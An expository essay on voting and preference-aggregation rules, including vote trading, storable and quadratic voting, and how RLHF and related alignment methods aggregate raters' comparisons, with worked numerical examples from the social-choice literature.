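Ann's vote became worthless because Bob had already reached a majority. If each option instead wins with a probability equal to its share of the votes, every vote adds the same amount to its option's chance of winning, so none is redundant. This might make a market for votes work better.

Xefteris and Ziros studied a market for votes in political systems that share power in proportion to votes. The mathematics is the same for a lottery if people care only about expected utility. According to Casella and Macé, Xefteris and Ziros found that the market makes everyone at least as well off on average as a ban on trade if each person's value for the proposal is private and everyone's values are independent draws from the same distribution. Under these conditions, other people's trades are as likely to help a voter who doesn't trade as to harm her. Since she can always decline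 to trade, she can't expect to lose from the market.

The gains are not guaranteed if everyone knows everyone else's values. The only buyers are then the keenest supporter and the keenest opponent, and in a large group their shares of the votes are roughly proportional to their values. If the keenest opponent cares three times as much as the keenest supporter, the proposal gets only about a quarter of the votes, even if nearly everyone favours it. Welfare can then be lower than without trade. Most small groups of stakeholders have at least some idea of who wants what, so they may be closer to this case than to the favourable one.

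Tsakas and colleagues (2020) tested this kind of market in the laboratory. Trade raised welfare when outcomes were proportional to votes and lowered it under majority rule, as the theory predicted. But the gains under the proportional system were less widespread than predicted, and some participants did worse over the long run than they would have without trade.

Deciding by lottery doesn't remove Riker and Brams's paradox either. Suppose the three voters decide each of the six proposals by separately drawing one of their ballots at random. Each proposal then passes with probability 2/3, so everyone's expected utility is 2 × 2/3 = 4/3. The trade of X for Y lowers the chance of both proposals to 1/3. Voters 2 and 3 each lose 1/3 × 2 and gain 1/3 × 4, a net gain of 2/3, while voter 1 loses 1/3 × 6 = 2. After all three trades, every proposal has a 1/3 chance of passing, and everyone's expected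 utility has fallen from 4/3 to 2/3.

Trading can also continue for longer than under majority rule, because votes on a losing side still affect the odds. For example, voter 1 can now give voter 3 her vote on X in return for his vote on Z. In expected utility, each loses a third of 3 and gains a third of 4. After two more such trades, each proposal's opponent holds all the votes on it, so every proposal is certain to fail and everyone again gets 0. A binding pact to pass every proposal would have given each voter 2.

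### A parliament of delegates

Some philosophers have relied on such bargaining to produce compromises. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) develops an idea that Nick Bostrom suggested in 2006. A person who is unsure which moral theory is right imagines a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to how likely she thinks it is to be true. Newberry and Ord tentatively prefer that the parliament use proportional chances voting. The delegates first negotiate, and may trade votes between motions, add new options or agree on a compromise. Each delegate then votes for one option, and each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes.

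Under proportional chances, the final count works like random dictatorship, but the bargaining beforehand can change which options people vote for. Even a small minority has some bargaining power. A bloc of 51 delegates out of 100 has no need to negotiate under plurality voting, but under proportional chances the other 49 still have a 49% chance of getting something the bloc may hate, so the bloc has a reason to offer them a better deal.

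In Newberry and Ord's main example, Kira is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. Of 100 delegates, 40 care only about human welfare and want the pork pie. Another 30 also care about the welfare of pigs, but not of clams, and prefer the linguine. Ten care about the welfare of all animals and want the curry, and 20 hold that eating pork is forbidden. Newberry and Ord expect the delegates to settle on the curry because none of them strongly objects to it. They call this the most plausible result and don't derive it from a theory of bargaining.

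The delegates believe that a lottery will decide, but the option with the most votes actually wins, so an option with little support can't win by chance. This works only because the delegates are imaginary. Real stakeholders would notice, and a majority that knew it would win anyway would stop bargaining.

Newberry and Ord also discuss how many decisions the parliament should make at once. If it makes them one at a time, its choices can cycle, and delegates can't concede a minor issue in exchange for a concession on a more important one later. If it makes them all at once, the bargaining becomes too complicated to predict. Riker and Brams's example adds another difficulty, because when pairs of delegates trade votes across motions, every theory can end up worse off, even under proportional chances.

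Stakeholders don't need a lottery when resources are divisible. In *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant discuss splitting donations between charities in proportion to one's confidence in the theories that recommend them. They report that philanthropists already distribute billions of dollars in roughly this way.

### A deal on C

In the example with 100 stakeholders, proportional chances voting without any deal is the same as random dictatorship, so the three groups again expect 0.54, 0.49 and 0.27. All three groups would do better if everyone agreed to vote for C.

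However, other deals besides C for certain would also be better for everyone than no deal. A's supporters could insist that some of them still vote for A. If A had a 10% chance and C had 90%, the three groups would get 0.64, 0.54 and 0.9, still more than each would get without a deal. B's supporters would benefit from such a deal as long as A's chance stayed below about 18%. B's supporters could make similar demands for B, so the result depends on who can hold out longer. Newberry and Ord leave this part of the bargaining open.

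Suppose the groups do agree on C. The table shows what happens if one or both of the large groups then break the deal and vote for their own favourites. Each cell lists the expected utility of A's supporters first, then that of B's supporters.

| | B's supporters vote for C | B's supporters vote for B |
|---|---|---|
| **A's supporters vote for C** | 0.60, 0.60 | 0.36, 0.76 |
| **A's supporters vote for A** | 0.78, 0.33 | 0.54, 0.49 |

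A's supporters gain 0.18 by breaking the deal and B's supporters gain 0.16, whatever the other group does. If both groups break it, they are back where they started, and both are worse off than if they had kept it. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Individuals have the same incentive on a smaller scale. As under MaxParC, a single supporter of A who breaks the deal gains 0.004, while each of B's supporters loses 0.006 and each of the 15 who prefer C loses 0.01. With a secret ballot, nobody would know who had broken the deal.

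The deal therefore has to be binding. If votes were physical ballots, as in Casella and Palfrey's theory, the 85 people in the large groups could give theirs to the 15 who prefer C, and those 15 would have no reason to vote for anything else. But each of the 85 would rather keep her own ballot while the others give theirs up, so the deal would have to ensure that nobody gives up a ballot unless all 85 do. Heitzig and Simmons's rules build a similar condition into the ballot.

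A group that votes often may be able to trade votes without enforcement, because people who break a deal risk losing support for their own proposals later. Casella and Macé describe a model by Carrubba and Volden in which this threat is enough if voters are patient enough. However, cooperation was only partial in an experiment by Fischbacher and Schudy, where people voted on a series of issues with open ballots. Some participants supported other people's proposals in the hope of a return, but early proposals passed more often than later ones, so people who helped first were not always repaid.

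## Does a fixed budget of votes curb exaggeration?

A stakeholder can also trade votes with herself, by casting fewer votes on a clause she hardly cares about and more on one that matters to her. She needs no partner, so nobody can break a promise to her. The economist Dennis Mueller suggested in 1973 giving each voter 1,000 points to spread over many yes-or-no issues. Range voting lets a voter exaggerate her scores on every issue. A fixed budget stops her from claiming to care intensely about all of them, because each point she puts on one issue is unavailable for the others.

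### Reports that must match a known distribution

*Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (Jackson and Sonnenschein, 2005) proved how well this idea can work in theory. In its example, two people choose between options a and b. Each person's preference for b over a is equally likely to be −2, −1, 1 or 2. If they vote and toss a coin whenever they disagree, one decision in eight goes to the person who cares less. Asking them how much they care doesn't help, because both would always claim the stronger preference.

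Now suppose they face 100 such decisions and each person must report each of the four values exactly 25 times. The rule treats the reports as true, chooses the option with the higher total and tosses a coin if there is a tie. A person then gets the option she favors 87.5% of the time when she reports 2 and 62.5% of the time when she reports 1. Suppose she wants b in two decisions, one worth 2 to her and the other worth 1. If she reports honestly, her expected value is 2 × 0.875 + 1 × 0.625 = 2.375. If she swaps the two reports, it is only 2.125. Because she has to use both reports, she does better to assign them honestly.

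The general proof uses the same kind of swap. When a person permutes her reports, their overall distribution stays the same, so the other people's expected utility doesn't change. If she gained from the permutation, the designer could have built it into the original rule and made her better off without making anyone else worse off. But Jackson and Sonnenschein assume the rule is ex ante efficient, so no such improvement exists.

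The quota forces some lies because people's true values rarely match it exactly. In this example, they must misreport about 32% of the time with four decisions, 7% with 100 and 0.7% with 10,000. In general, the share of forced lies shrinks in proportion to 1/√K, where K is the number of decisions. As K grows, average utility in every equilibrium approaches what the rule would produce if everyone were honest. Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel (2022), in *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)*, corrected a bound in the definition of a nearly truthful report, but the theorem still holds with a looser bound.

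With three or more people, a group could coordinate its reports against someone else. The rule therefore replaces the group's reports with random ones if they are suspiciously related to other people's. Any gain from collusion then vanishes as K grows.

The theorem requires a lot:

- The designer knows how each person's values are distributed.
- Those values are independent between people and between decisions.
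- Utilities are separable across decisions.
- There are many decisions of the same kind.

The first condition is the hardest to meet. If the designer assumes that people feel strongly about half of the decisions, but one stakeholder feels strongly about 80% of them, that stakeholder has to understate her preference in at least 30% of the decisions. According to *Prior-Free Delegation* (2026), Ball and Kattwinkel have since bounded the errors that such mistaken quotas cause and shown that no other way of linking decisions gives a better guarantee. The paper itself studies a person who delegates several decisions to someone better informed. It finds that linking the decisions doesn't help her if she doesn't know how their circumstances are related and prepares for the worst case.

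### Storable votes

Storable votes, which Alessandra Casella proposed in 2005, need no quota. Each voter gets as many votes as there are yes-or-no issues and can cast several on the same issue. Rafael Hortala-Vallve developed a similar rule independently. No voter has a reason to vote against the side she prefers, so her only decision is how many votes to put on each issue.

Suppose 60 stakeholders support two clauses and 40 oppose both. Each supporter values the first clause at 1 and the second at 3, while each opponent would lose 3 from the first and 1 from the second. Majority voting passes both. Now suppose everyone gets one bonus vote and uses it on the clause they care about most. The first clause fails by 80 votes to 60, and the second passes by 120 to 40. If we count what each person gains by being on the winning side, welfare rises from 240 to 300. Trading votes could not have helped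 the 40 opponents, because under majority voting they lose on both clauses and have no decisive vote to offer.

However, the 60 can stop this by coordinating. If 21 of them move their bonus votes to the first clause, it passes by 81 to 80, and the second clause is safe even if all the opponents move their bonus votes there. A minority is better protected when the larger side is loosely organised or its members have different priorities.

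In a large electorate with independent preferences, voters tend to put all their movable votes on one issue. Suppose a voter values winning one issue at 3 and another at 4. If each vote has the same small chance q of deciding either issue, a vote on the first is worth 3q and a vote on the second is worth 4q. She does best by putting every vote on the second, and the same would be true if the intensities were 3.99 and 4. The same incentive pushes range-voting scores to 0 or 1.

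Casella and Andrew Gelman concluded that a referendum could simply give people one regular vote on each issue plus a single bonus vote. They proved, as Casella and Macé explain, that the bonus vote, whatever its weight, makes expected welfare higher than under majority voting if nobody can predict which side of an issue will be larger or care more.

The bonus vote's weight does matter if everyone is known to be equally likely to take either side. With four issues and intensities spread evenly between 0 and 1, a voter's top issue is worth 0.8 on average, compared with 0.5 across all four issues. A bonus equal to one regular vote then produces a gain over random decisions about 6% larger than majority voting does. A bonus of more than about 3.3 regular votes would do worse than majority voting, because the results would depend too much on where a few heavy votes fell.

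### Votes at a quadratic cost

Quadratic voting discourages people from piling votes onto one issue by making each further vote on it more expensive. Casting v votes costs v², so two votes cost 4 and three cost 9. Eric Posner and Glen Weyl proposed the rule for democratic politics in *Voting Squared* (2015). In the original version, people pay with money, while later versions use a fixed budget of credits.

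Take money first. A voter gains x if her side wins, each vote raises its chance of winning by p, and v votes cost c × v². Her expected gain is

p × x × v − c × v²

The derivative is p × x − 2c × v, which is zero at v = p × x / (2c), so she buys votes in proportion to her intensity. If p/(2c) is 0.2, someone with an intensity of 3 buys 0.6 votes and someone with an intensity of 4 buys 0.8. Three people with an intensity of 3 then outvote two opponents with an intensity of 4 by 1.8 to 1.6. This result is efficient because the three people's intensities total 9 and their opponents' total 8. The organiser returns the money by giving each voter the average of what the others paid, which doesn't affect how many votes anyone wants to buy.

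With credits, a single voter has one credit to divide between an issue worth 3 to her and another worth 4. If she casts a votes on the first and b on the second, she wants to maximise

q × (3a + 4b), subject to a² + b² = 1

The best division of credits is the one where the last bit of credit gains the same on both issues. Increasing a slightly uses 2a credits and gains 3q per extra vote, while increasing b slightly uses 2b credits and gains 4q. So 3/(2a) = 4/(2b), and a and b are in the ratio 3 to 4. The budget then gives a = 0.6 and b = 0.8, which use 0.36 and 0.64 credits. With more issues, the number of votes on each is its intensity divided by the square root of the sum of the squared intensities.

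Her best option is to divide her votes honestly, which is worth 5q to her. Treating the issues as equally important is worth only slightly less, at 4.95q, and putting all her votes on the stronger issue is worth 4q.

Votes cast under the budget show only how a person's issues compare with each other. Someone with intensities of 30 and 40 also casts 0.6 and 0.8 votes, so a stakeholder who cares intensely about everything gets no more say than one who barely cares. Giving everyone equal credits is a form of the equal-variance scaling that Cotton-Barratt and colleagues favour. Across all possible combinations of results, weighted equally, the variance of a person's utility is a quarter of the sum of her squared intensities. The budget gives everyone the same total of squared votes, so utilities measured in votes all have the same variance.

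### Uneven influence and unequal wealth

Both derivations assume that every vote has the same influence. This is only approximately true in a large electorate, and Steven Lalley and Weyl showed that the approximation can fail for a few voters with extreme preferences. They proved that such voters are rare enough for the money version to remain efficient in the limit as the electorate grows.

The budget version also requires a vote to have the same influence on every issue. Suppose our voter thinks the first issue is twice as likely to be close as the second. She then acts as if her intensities were 6 and 4 and casts 0.83 and 0.55 votes, putting more votes on the issue she cares about less. Casella and Macé suggest that people may ignore such differences in influence, in which case the rule works as intended. If voters do consider them but have different expectations, the vote totals no longer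 measure how much each side cares.

When voters pay with money, their wealth also affects how many votes they buy. A voter buys votes in proportion to what she is willing to pay, which is her intensity divided by the value to her of an extra dollar. If an extra dollar is worth a tenth as much to someone ten times as rich, that person buys ten times as many votes for the same intensity. Casella and Macé therefore prefer budgets of credits.

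### How voters can pool their credits

A quadratic cost also gives voters who agree a reason to share the votes on each issue among themselves. Casella and Macé give an example in which two voters agree about two issues. One spends 4 credits on the first issue and the other spends 4 on the second, so each buys 2 votes. If each instead buys one vote on each issue, both issues still get 2 votes, but each voter spends only 2 credits and can use the other 2 elsewhere.

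Georgescu, Fox and colleagues (2024) show in *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting* that opponents can also collude. Suppose five people plan to cast 7, −9, 5, −1 and 1 votes on an option, with negative numbers counting against it. The votes total 3 and use 157 credits. If they cancel the opposing votes and cast 0, 0, 2, 0 and 1 instead, the total is still 3, but they use only 5 credits and nobody uses more than before. With storable votes, each vote uses the same amount of the budget, so spreading votes between people saves nothing.

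Weyl argued that a coalition has to be fairly large to make quadratic voting inefficient. Georgescu and colleagues mention a size equal to the square root of the population, which for a state like California would be over 6,000 people. If the same rule held for our 100 stakeholders, ten would be enough, and ten people could easily meet and agree on how to vote. The main safeguard is a secret ballot, which makes such deals hard to enforce.

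### Laboratory and survey results

Goeree and Zhang (2016), in *One Man, One Bid*, tested the money version with groups of three and groups of eleven, which had to choose between two alternatives. Some participants had a lot at stake and others had little. The groups used both majority voting and quadratic bidding for 20 rounds, then chose one of the two for the last 20. Of the 20 groups of eleven, 18 chose bidding.

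Bidding lost 7% of the possible gain in groups of three and 13% in groups of eleven, while majority voting lost 22% and 28%. Participants with little at stake bought more votes than theory predicted, while those with a lot at stake bought about the predicted number, so the totals understated the difference in intensity. Those with little at stake benefited most, partly because of the rebates. These results concern a single choice and real payments, so they don't show how people would divide a budget of credits.

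Casella, Gelman and Palfrey tested a fixed budget of votes in *An Experimental Study of Storable Votes*. Participants cast more votes when they cared more, though not in the numbers the theoretical equilibrium required. Welfare still came close to the predicted level, which is encouraging because few voters could calculate the equilibrium.

Casella and Sanchez (2017), in *Democracy and Intensity of Preferences*, recruited 647 Californians online in May 2016 to vote on four propositions that campaigners were preparing for that year's state ballot. The propositions concerned bilingual education, reporting undocumented immigrants to the federal authorities, teachers' tenure, and public votes on large infrastructure projects. Participants first voted on all four and divided 100 points among them according to importance. About half then got one bonus vote. The others used a simplified form of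 quadratic voting in which they could cast four votes of weight 1, three of weight 1.2, two of weight 1.5 or one of weight 2. Exact quadratic voting would have given weights of 1, 1.15, 1.41 and 2.

Neither method changed the result on any proposition. To estimate what might happen in similar electorates, Casella and Sanchez redrew each sample 10,000 times and repeated the count under several assumptions about how people use their votes. The table shows averages over those assumptions. A welfare share of 0% is no better than random decisions, and 100% is the best possible.

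| | Storable votes sample | Quadratic voting sample |
|---|---|---|
| Simulations in which a minority won at least once | 35% | 30% |
| Welfare share under the new method | 85% | 98% |
| Welfare share under majority voting | 71% | 94% |
| Simulations with a minority win in which welfare fell | 11% | 31% |

Majority voting already did well in the second sample, which left little room for improvement and made harmful minority victories more likely. When Casella and Sanchez combined the samples, the welfare shares were 97% for quadratic voting, 94% for storable votes and 89% for majority voting, but none of these differences was statistically significant. Participants also concentrated their votes more than theory recommended, with 40% choosing the single heavy vote compared with the recommended 24%. And the welfare figures depend on the importance points, which participants had no incentive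 to report accurately.

Evidence from crowdfunding is also relevant because some platforms divide money between projects using a related formula called quadratic funding. Each project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions. *Fair Decisions through Plurality* (2025), which presents results from such a platform, notes that the square root of this amount is the number of votes the project would get under quadratic voting. An organiser can therefore turn an improved funding formula into a voting rule by taking the square root, though people giving their own money may behave differently from people spending credits.

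### A single choice among rival objectives

A fixed budget of votes is useless if the stakeholders have only a single choice to make between two options. As Goeree and Zhang note, everyone would spend the whole budget on the option they prefer, which amounts to a majority vote. Charging money for votes works for a single choice because a voter can spend what she saves on something else.

Three options leave some room for a trade-off. In Georgescu and colleagues' version, each voter divides credits between votes for and against each option, and the option with the highest total wins. In the example with 100 stakeholders, suppose everyone has one credit and thinks that all three pairs of options are equally likely to be in a close race. The best ballots are then:

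| Stakeholders | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 0.66 | −0.75 | 0.09 |
| 40 | −0.75 | 0.66 | 0.09 |
| 15 | −0.60 | −0.18 | 0.78 |
| **Total** | **−9.4** | **−10.2** | **19.7** |

C wins, but if the two large groups value C at only 0.1, A wins with 8.8 votes to B's 8.6. So in this example the rule elects the compromise only when it is a good one. But the ballots are again people's utilities on the equal-variance scale, so adding option D, which nobody wants to win, still changes the winner from C to B. Georgescu and colleagues prove that irrelevant options make no difference if voters don't change their votes on the other options. Voters are unlikely to meet this condition when every vote against D has to come out of a fixed budget.

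The rule also stops working well once voters have firmer expectations. If everyone thinks that only A and C can win, A's supporters cast 0.71 votes for A and 0.71 against C, whether they value C at 0.6 or at 0.1. Everyone else does the opposite, and C beats A just as it would in a majority vote. B would get no votes for or against it and finish ahead of A, so the expectation would turn out to be wrong. A supporter of A who thinks the race is between B and C should use her whole budget on those two and give her favourite nothing. Under range voting, she could give A full marks without losing any influence over the race between B and C.

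A group can create more room for trade-offs by dividing the specification into parts, such as the clauses of a code of conduct. This works only if utilities are separable, meaning that how much a stakeholder values one part doesn't depend on what the group decides about the others. A stakeholder who wants a hospital to publish its records only if it also removes patients' names can't express this by voting on the two clauses separately. If options A, B and C are rival objectives, such as maximising total health or treating the sickest first, they may not be divisible.

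Whoever divides the specification into clauses also gains some power. Opponents can weaken a voter's influence on the existing clauses by proposing another that she has to defeat. Suppose the voter with intensities of 3 and 4 faces an extra clause that would reduce her utility by 12. If she thinks it could pass, she casts 0.92 votes against it, and her votes on the other two clauses fall from 0.6 and 0.8 to 0.23 and 0.31.

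Repeating the same choice every year would give the stakeholders many decisions, but a budget reveals intensity only if a person cares more in some years than in others. If the values A's supporters place on A, B and C don't change from year to year, they have no reason to save votes for a later year, and the way they spread their votes doesn't show how much they care.

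## What has been found for AI systems trained on many people's preferences?

Developers of language models routinely merge many people's judgements into one objective, but they seldom ask for utilities. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people called raters or labellers pick which of two responses to the same prompt they prefer. The developer uses these choices to fit a reward, which is a score for every possible response, and then trains the model to produce responses with high scores. The reward serves as the specification, and the fitting procedure as the voting rule.

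### How comparisons become one reward

The usual procedure assumes that

chance that a rater prefers X to Y = 1 / (1 + e^(r(Y) − r(X)))

where r is the reward. This is the Bradley–Terry model, and the developer chooses the rewards that make the raters' actual choices most likely. If all raters had the same tastes and only made random mistakes, the rewards would recover those tastes.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, prove that when raters disagree, the fitted rewards rank responses in the same order as the Borda count, an old voting rule. A response's Borda score is the share of comparisons it wins against randomly drawn rivals. At the best fit, the share of wins that the model predicts for each response equals its actual share. Because the predicted share rises with the reward, ranking responses by reward gives the same order as ranking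 them by Borda score. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a separate reward for each response.

Suppose the 100 stakeholders of the original example act as raters and always pick the option they prefer. C wins 57.5% of its comparisons, B 47.5% and A 45%, which gives rewards of about 0.20, −0.07 and −0.13. Training can turn these small differences in reward into large differences in probability. In theory, it multiplies each response's original probability by e^(β × r) and rescales the results to add up to 1, where r is the response's reward and β measures how hard the developer pushes towards high rewards. If the model starts with equal chances for all three options, C ends up with a 40% chance when β is 1 and 99% when β is 20.

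*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* gives an example in which this rule overrides a majority. Two people rank red first, green second and blue last, and three people rank blue first, red second and green last. With 2, 1 and 0 points for the three places, red gets 7 points, blue 6 and green 2. Without green, blue would beat red by three votes to two. Everyone ranks green directly below red, so green acts like a slightly worse copy of red and earns red an extra point from each person. Language models produce many near-copies of the same answer. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction by Procaccia and colleagues that gives less weight to responses with many similar ones, which requires the developer to decide how to measure similarity.

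Whether red's victory is a failure, as the paper treats it, depends on how much blue's supporters like red. On the 0–1 scale, blue has a total welfare of 3, and red has 2 plus the values that blue's three supporters assign to it. If they each value red above one third, red is the better choice.

### Inconsistent raters reveal more

If raters always pick the option they prefer, their comparisons contain no more information than rankings. C would then win the example even if the two large groups valued it at only 0.1. Real raters are less consistent, and their inconsistency can reveal how strongly they feel. Suppose they follow the Bradley–Terry formula with their own utilities multiplied by 5 in place of r. Someone who values one option 0.1 above another picks it 62% of the time, and 95% of the time if the gap is 0.6. C wins 60% of its comparisons if the large groups value it at 0.6, but only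 42%, the lowest share of the three, if they value it at 0.1.

However, the formula gives large differences in preference less than proportional weight. Suppose 70 raters prefer X to Y by 0.2 points and 30 prefer Y to X by 1 point. With the same multiplier, X wins 51% of comparisons, although Y's supporters would gain 30 points in total from Y and X's supporters would gain only 14 from X.

Halpern and colleagues report worst-case limits by Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang for utilities that lie between 0 and 1 but need not span that range. The limits depend on the multiplier η, which is larger when raters are more consistent. When η is large and each rater makes one comparison, no method can guarantee more than about 2/η of the best available welfare. RLHF without any limit on how far training may move the model guarantees at most about 1/η, and possibly only on the order of 1/η². The limits get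 worse as raters become more consistent because their answers then carry less information about how strong their preferences are.

With only one comparison per person, a population that is indifferent between two responses looks the same as one split evenly between strong opposing preferences. Under some assumptions about how tastes vary, asking each person for two comparisons, or for the best of three responses, is enough to work out the mix of preferences in the population. How long a rater takes to answer can also indicate how strong their preference is.

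### Unanimous preferences that training reverses

Halpern and colleagues' proof assumes that each response can have its own score, but a real reward model must score responses outside its training data, so it computes scores from the responses' features. Scoring this way can violate even ex post efficiency. In 2024, Ge and colleagues showed that the best-fitting linear reward can rank Y above X when every voter prefers X.

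Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, use an example with a single voter to explain the problem. In a version with numbers added, the voter's utility is 0.5 times a response's first feature plus 1 times its second.

| Response | Features | Voter's utility | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1, 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Y | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Z | −0.1, 0.1 | 0.05 | −0.09 |

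The voter prefers Z to Y, but the fitted reward ranks Y above Z because the size of its weights is limited: their squares must add up to 1. X differs from the other two responses mainly in its first feature, so putting nearly all the weight on that feature fits two of the three comparisons well. Y and Z are so similar that the comparison between them has little effect on the overall fit. With several voters, disagreement limits the weights much as an explicit limit does, because large weights in any disputed direction make some voters' choices look very unlikely.

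Hollender and Kraiczy mainly have in mind training in which the "voters" are principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. A response could then get a higher reward than one that is more helpful and less toxic. This can also happen with more flexible rewards, including polynomials of any fixed degree and small neural networks of any fixed width whose parameters are suitably limited. Hollender and Kraiczy show that the guarantee holds for linear rewards in an idealised case where the comparisons are spread evenly over all directions and all pairs of responses are equally far apart. This suggests that developers could reduce the problem by choosing which pairs to compare. Even then, the reward may not follow a consistent majority ranking. These results concern honest voters, and the comparisons record only which response a voter prefers, not how much.

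### One labeller who overstates

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study what happens when labellers try to steer the model. Each labeller's utility is a weighted sum of known features, and she can answer the comparisons as if she had different weights. They examine a method that estimates each labeller's weights, adds them up and chooses the action with the highest total, making a cautious allowance for estimation errors.

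Suppose one labeller cares only about feature 1 and another only about feature 2, each with a weight of 1. Action a has 0.5 units of each feature, while action b has 0.75 of feature 1 and none of feature 2. If both labellers are honest, a wins with a total reported utility of 1 to b's 0.75. But if the first labeller falsely reports a weight of −1 on feature 2, a's total falls to 0.5, so b wins and her true utility rises from 0.5 to 0.75.

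Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that misreporting can cause a far greater loss, wiping out almost all welfare even with unlimited data. Suppose 99 of 100 labellers each get about 0.01 from action a, or almost 1 in total. The remaining labeller gets nothing from a and 0.01 from action b, which also has a lot of a third feature that nobody cares about. If she claims to care only about that feature, with the largest weight the method allows, b appears to be worth slightly more to her than a is to the other 99 together. The method then chooses b, and welfare falls from almost 1 to 0.01.

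In this example, one person can outweigh the other 99 because those 99 have weak preferences and the method counts them as weak. Under 0–1 scaling, each of them would have a full point at stake, and action a would win by 99 to 1. Scaling would stop one person from outweighing everyone else in a choice between two actions, though it would not stop all manipulation, as the earlier sections showed.

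### Does honesty cost a factor of k?

Kleine Buening and colleagues also claim that with k labellers, no strategyproof method can guarantee more than 1/k of the best available welfare. With 100 labellers, the guarantee would be at most 1%.

For methods that don't use chance, the proof is sound if there are at least four actions. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem implies that such a method either always follows one labeller or can choose between only two actions. If it follows one labeller, her favourite action might be worthless to everyone else, while her second choice, which she likes almost as much, is everyone else's favourite. If it can choose between only two actions, both actions might be nearly worthless to everyone.

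But a trained model can randomise, and the theorem doesn't cover randomised methods. The short proof in the main text applies it to them anyway. The appendix uses Gibbard's 1978 theorem on lotteries, but describes the permitted rules as mixtures of dictatorships and choices between two fixed options. Gibbard's theorem also permits other rules that use only one ballot, and one of these does much better than random dictatorship in the appendix's own example. In that example, as in Dutta and colleagues' example with 1,000 voters, everyone has a different favourite and likes the same second choice almost as much. With 100 labellers, random dictatorship yields a welfare of about 1 out of 100. Drawing a labeller at random and tossing a coin between their top two actions is also strategyproof, and yields about 50.5.

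This part of the argument holds with a different example. Suppose each of the 100 labellers values a different set of 999 actions at 1, action X at very slightly less, and everything else at almost nothing. X has a welfare of nearly 100, and every other action has about 1. A one-ballot rule that treats all actions alike can't give X a better chance than any of the 999 actions ranked above it, so X wins at most one time in 1,000. Contests between two random actions hardly help, because a pair drawn from almost 100,000 actions seldom includes X. Expected welfare is therefore at most about 1.1% of the maximum. So the 1/k limit is essentially right for all the rules in Gibbard's theorem when there are enough actions, and a language model has an enormous number of possible responses.

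The limit does not hold when there are only a few actions to choose from. If no action has negative utility for anyone, a uniformly random choice among three actions gives at least a third of the best welfare in expectation, however many labellers there are. Under the same condition, random dictatorship with k labellers always gives at least 1/k of the best welfare in expectation, because each labeller likes her own favourite at least as much as the best action for the group.

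The appendix has another gap. It assigns one fixed set of utilities to each ranking, so it shows only that people with those utilities have no reason to lie under a strategyproof method. Gibbard's theorem requires honesty to be best for all utilities. Randomised methods that combine the utilities of several labellers might therefore still do better than 1/k. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen left much the same question open.

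### A median for every feature

To get around the limit, Kleine Buening and colleagues restrict the problem and use medians. Their method has four steps:

1. Estimate each labeller's weights from her comparisons.
2. Work out how far off each estimate could plausibly be.
3. Take the median weight on each feature, for every combination of weights within those margins.
4. Choose the behaviour that does best under the least favourable of these medians.

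The main assumption is that the model can raise or lower its average amount of each feature without affecting the others. The model then produces as much as possible of every feature with a positive median weight and as little as possible of the rest. In effect, the labellers hold a majority vote on each feature, and nobody can gain by lying if the method has the exact reported weights. The assumption is strong for a language model because, for example, more detailed answers are usually longer.

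Because the method has to estimate the weights, a labeller may gain a little by lying. Her gain is at most of order √(d/n), where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons each labeller makes. The bound also depends on how well her comparisons cover everything the model might do, since a lie could push the model towards behaviour they barely cover.

The welfare loss is at most of order √(d/k) + k × √(d/n), again multiplied by a measure of coverage. Ignoring constants, with 100 labellers (k) and ten features (d), the second term falls below 1 only when each labeller makes more than 100,000 comparisons (n).

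As more labellers take part, the median of their weights approaches the average if the weights are spread symmetrically. The proof that the first term vanishes relies on this, but it assumes only that extreme weights are rare. Suppose 60% of labellers have a weight of −0.25 on some feature and 40% have a weight of 0.75. The average is 0.15, so more of the feature would raise total welfare. The median is −0.25, so the method reduces the feature, and adding labellers doesn't help. Like the medians in earlier sections, this one resists exaggeration by ignoring how strongly people feel.

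### Training towards a maximal lottery

*Jackpot!* proposes replacing RLHF with the maximal lottery, the mixture of responses that no other mixture beats in expected majority comparisons. There are too many possible responses to list, but a method called Nash learning from human feedback can train a model through self-play. Two versions of the model each produce a response, a learned model of the raters' preferences predicts which one people would prefer, and training continues until no alternative would win more than half the time. *Jackpot!* proves that this method approximates the maximal lottery. In its experiments, the resulting models followed majorities and handled cyclic preferences better than models trained with standard RLHF, and irrelevant options affected them less.

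In the colour example, the method picks blue, no matter how much blue's supporters like red. But when raters' inconsistency follows the Bradley–Terry model, it makes better use of the information in their answers. Halpern and colleagues report that it achieves the best possible worst-case guarantee, about 2/η, which is at least twice what RLHF can guarantee.

Like the maximal lottery, the method is not strategyproof. When there are only two responses, the method and RLHF both always choose the one the majority prefers, however small the majority.

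### Giving each group its share

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, want how often a model gives each response to reflect how many people support it. Random dictatorship would do this exactly, but it requires knowing everyone's favourite. Two populations with different favourites can produce identical comparison data, so no method that uses only the pooled comparisons can reproduce random dictatorship.

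Their method uses an upper limit on each option's support. In the example with 100 stakeholders, 55 prefer B to A but only 40 prefer B to C, so B can be the favourite of at most 40. The same reasoning gives limits of 45 for A and 55 for C. The method then makes the probabilities proportional to these limits:

- A: 45/140 = 32%
- B: 40/140 = 29%
- C: 55/140 = 39%

A and B each get 71% of the share that random dictatorship would give them, and C gets far more than its 15%. Expected welfare is 53.1, compared with 48.0 under random dictatorship. But the probabilities depend only on which option people prefer, not on how much they prefer it. If the two large groups value C at only 0.1, the probabilities stay the same and expected welfare falls to 36.4, below the 41.6 under random dictatorship.

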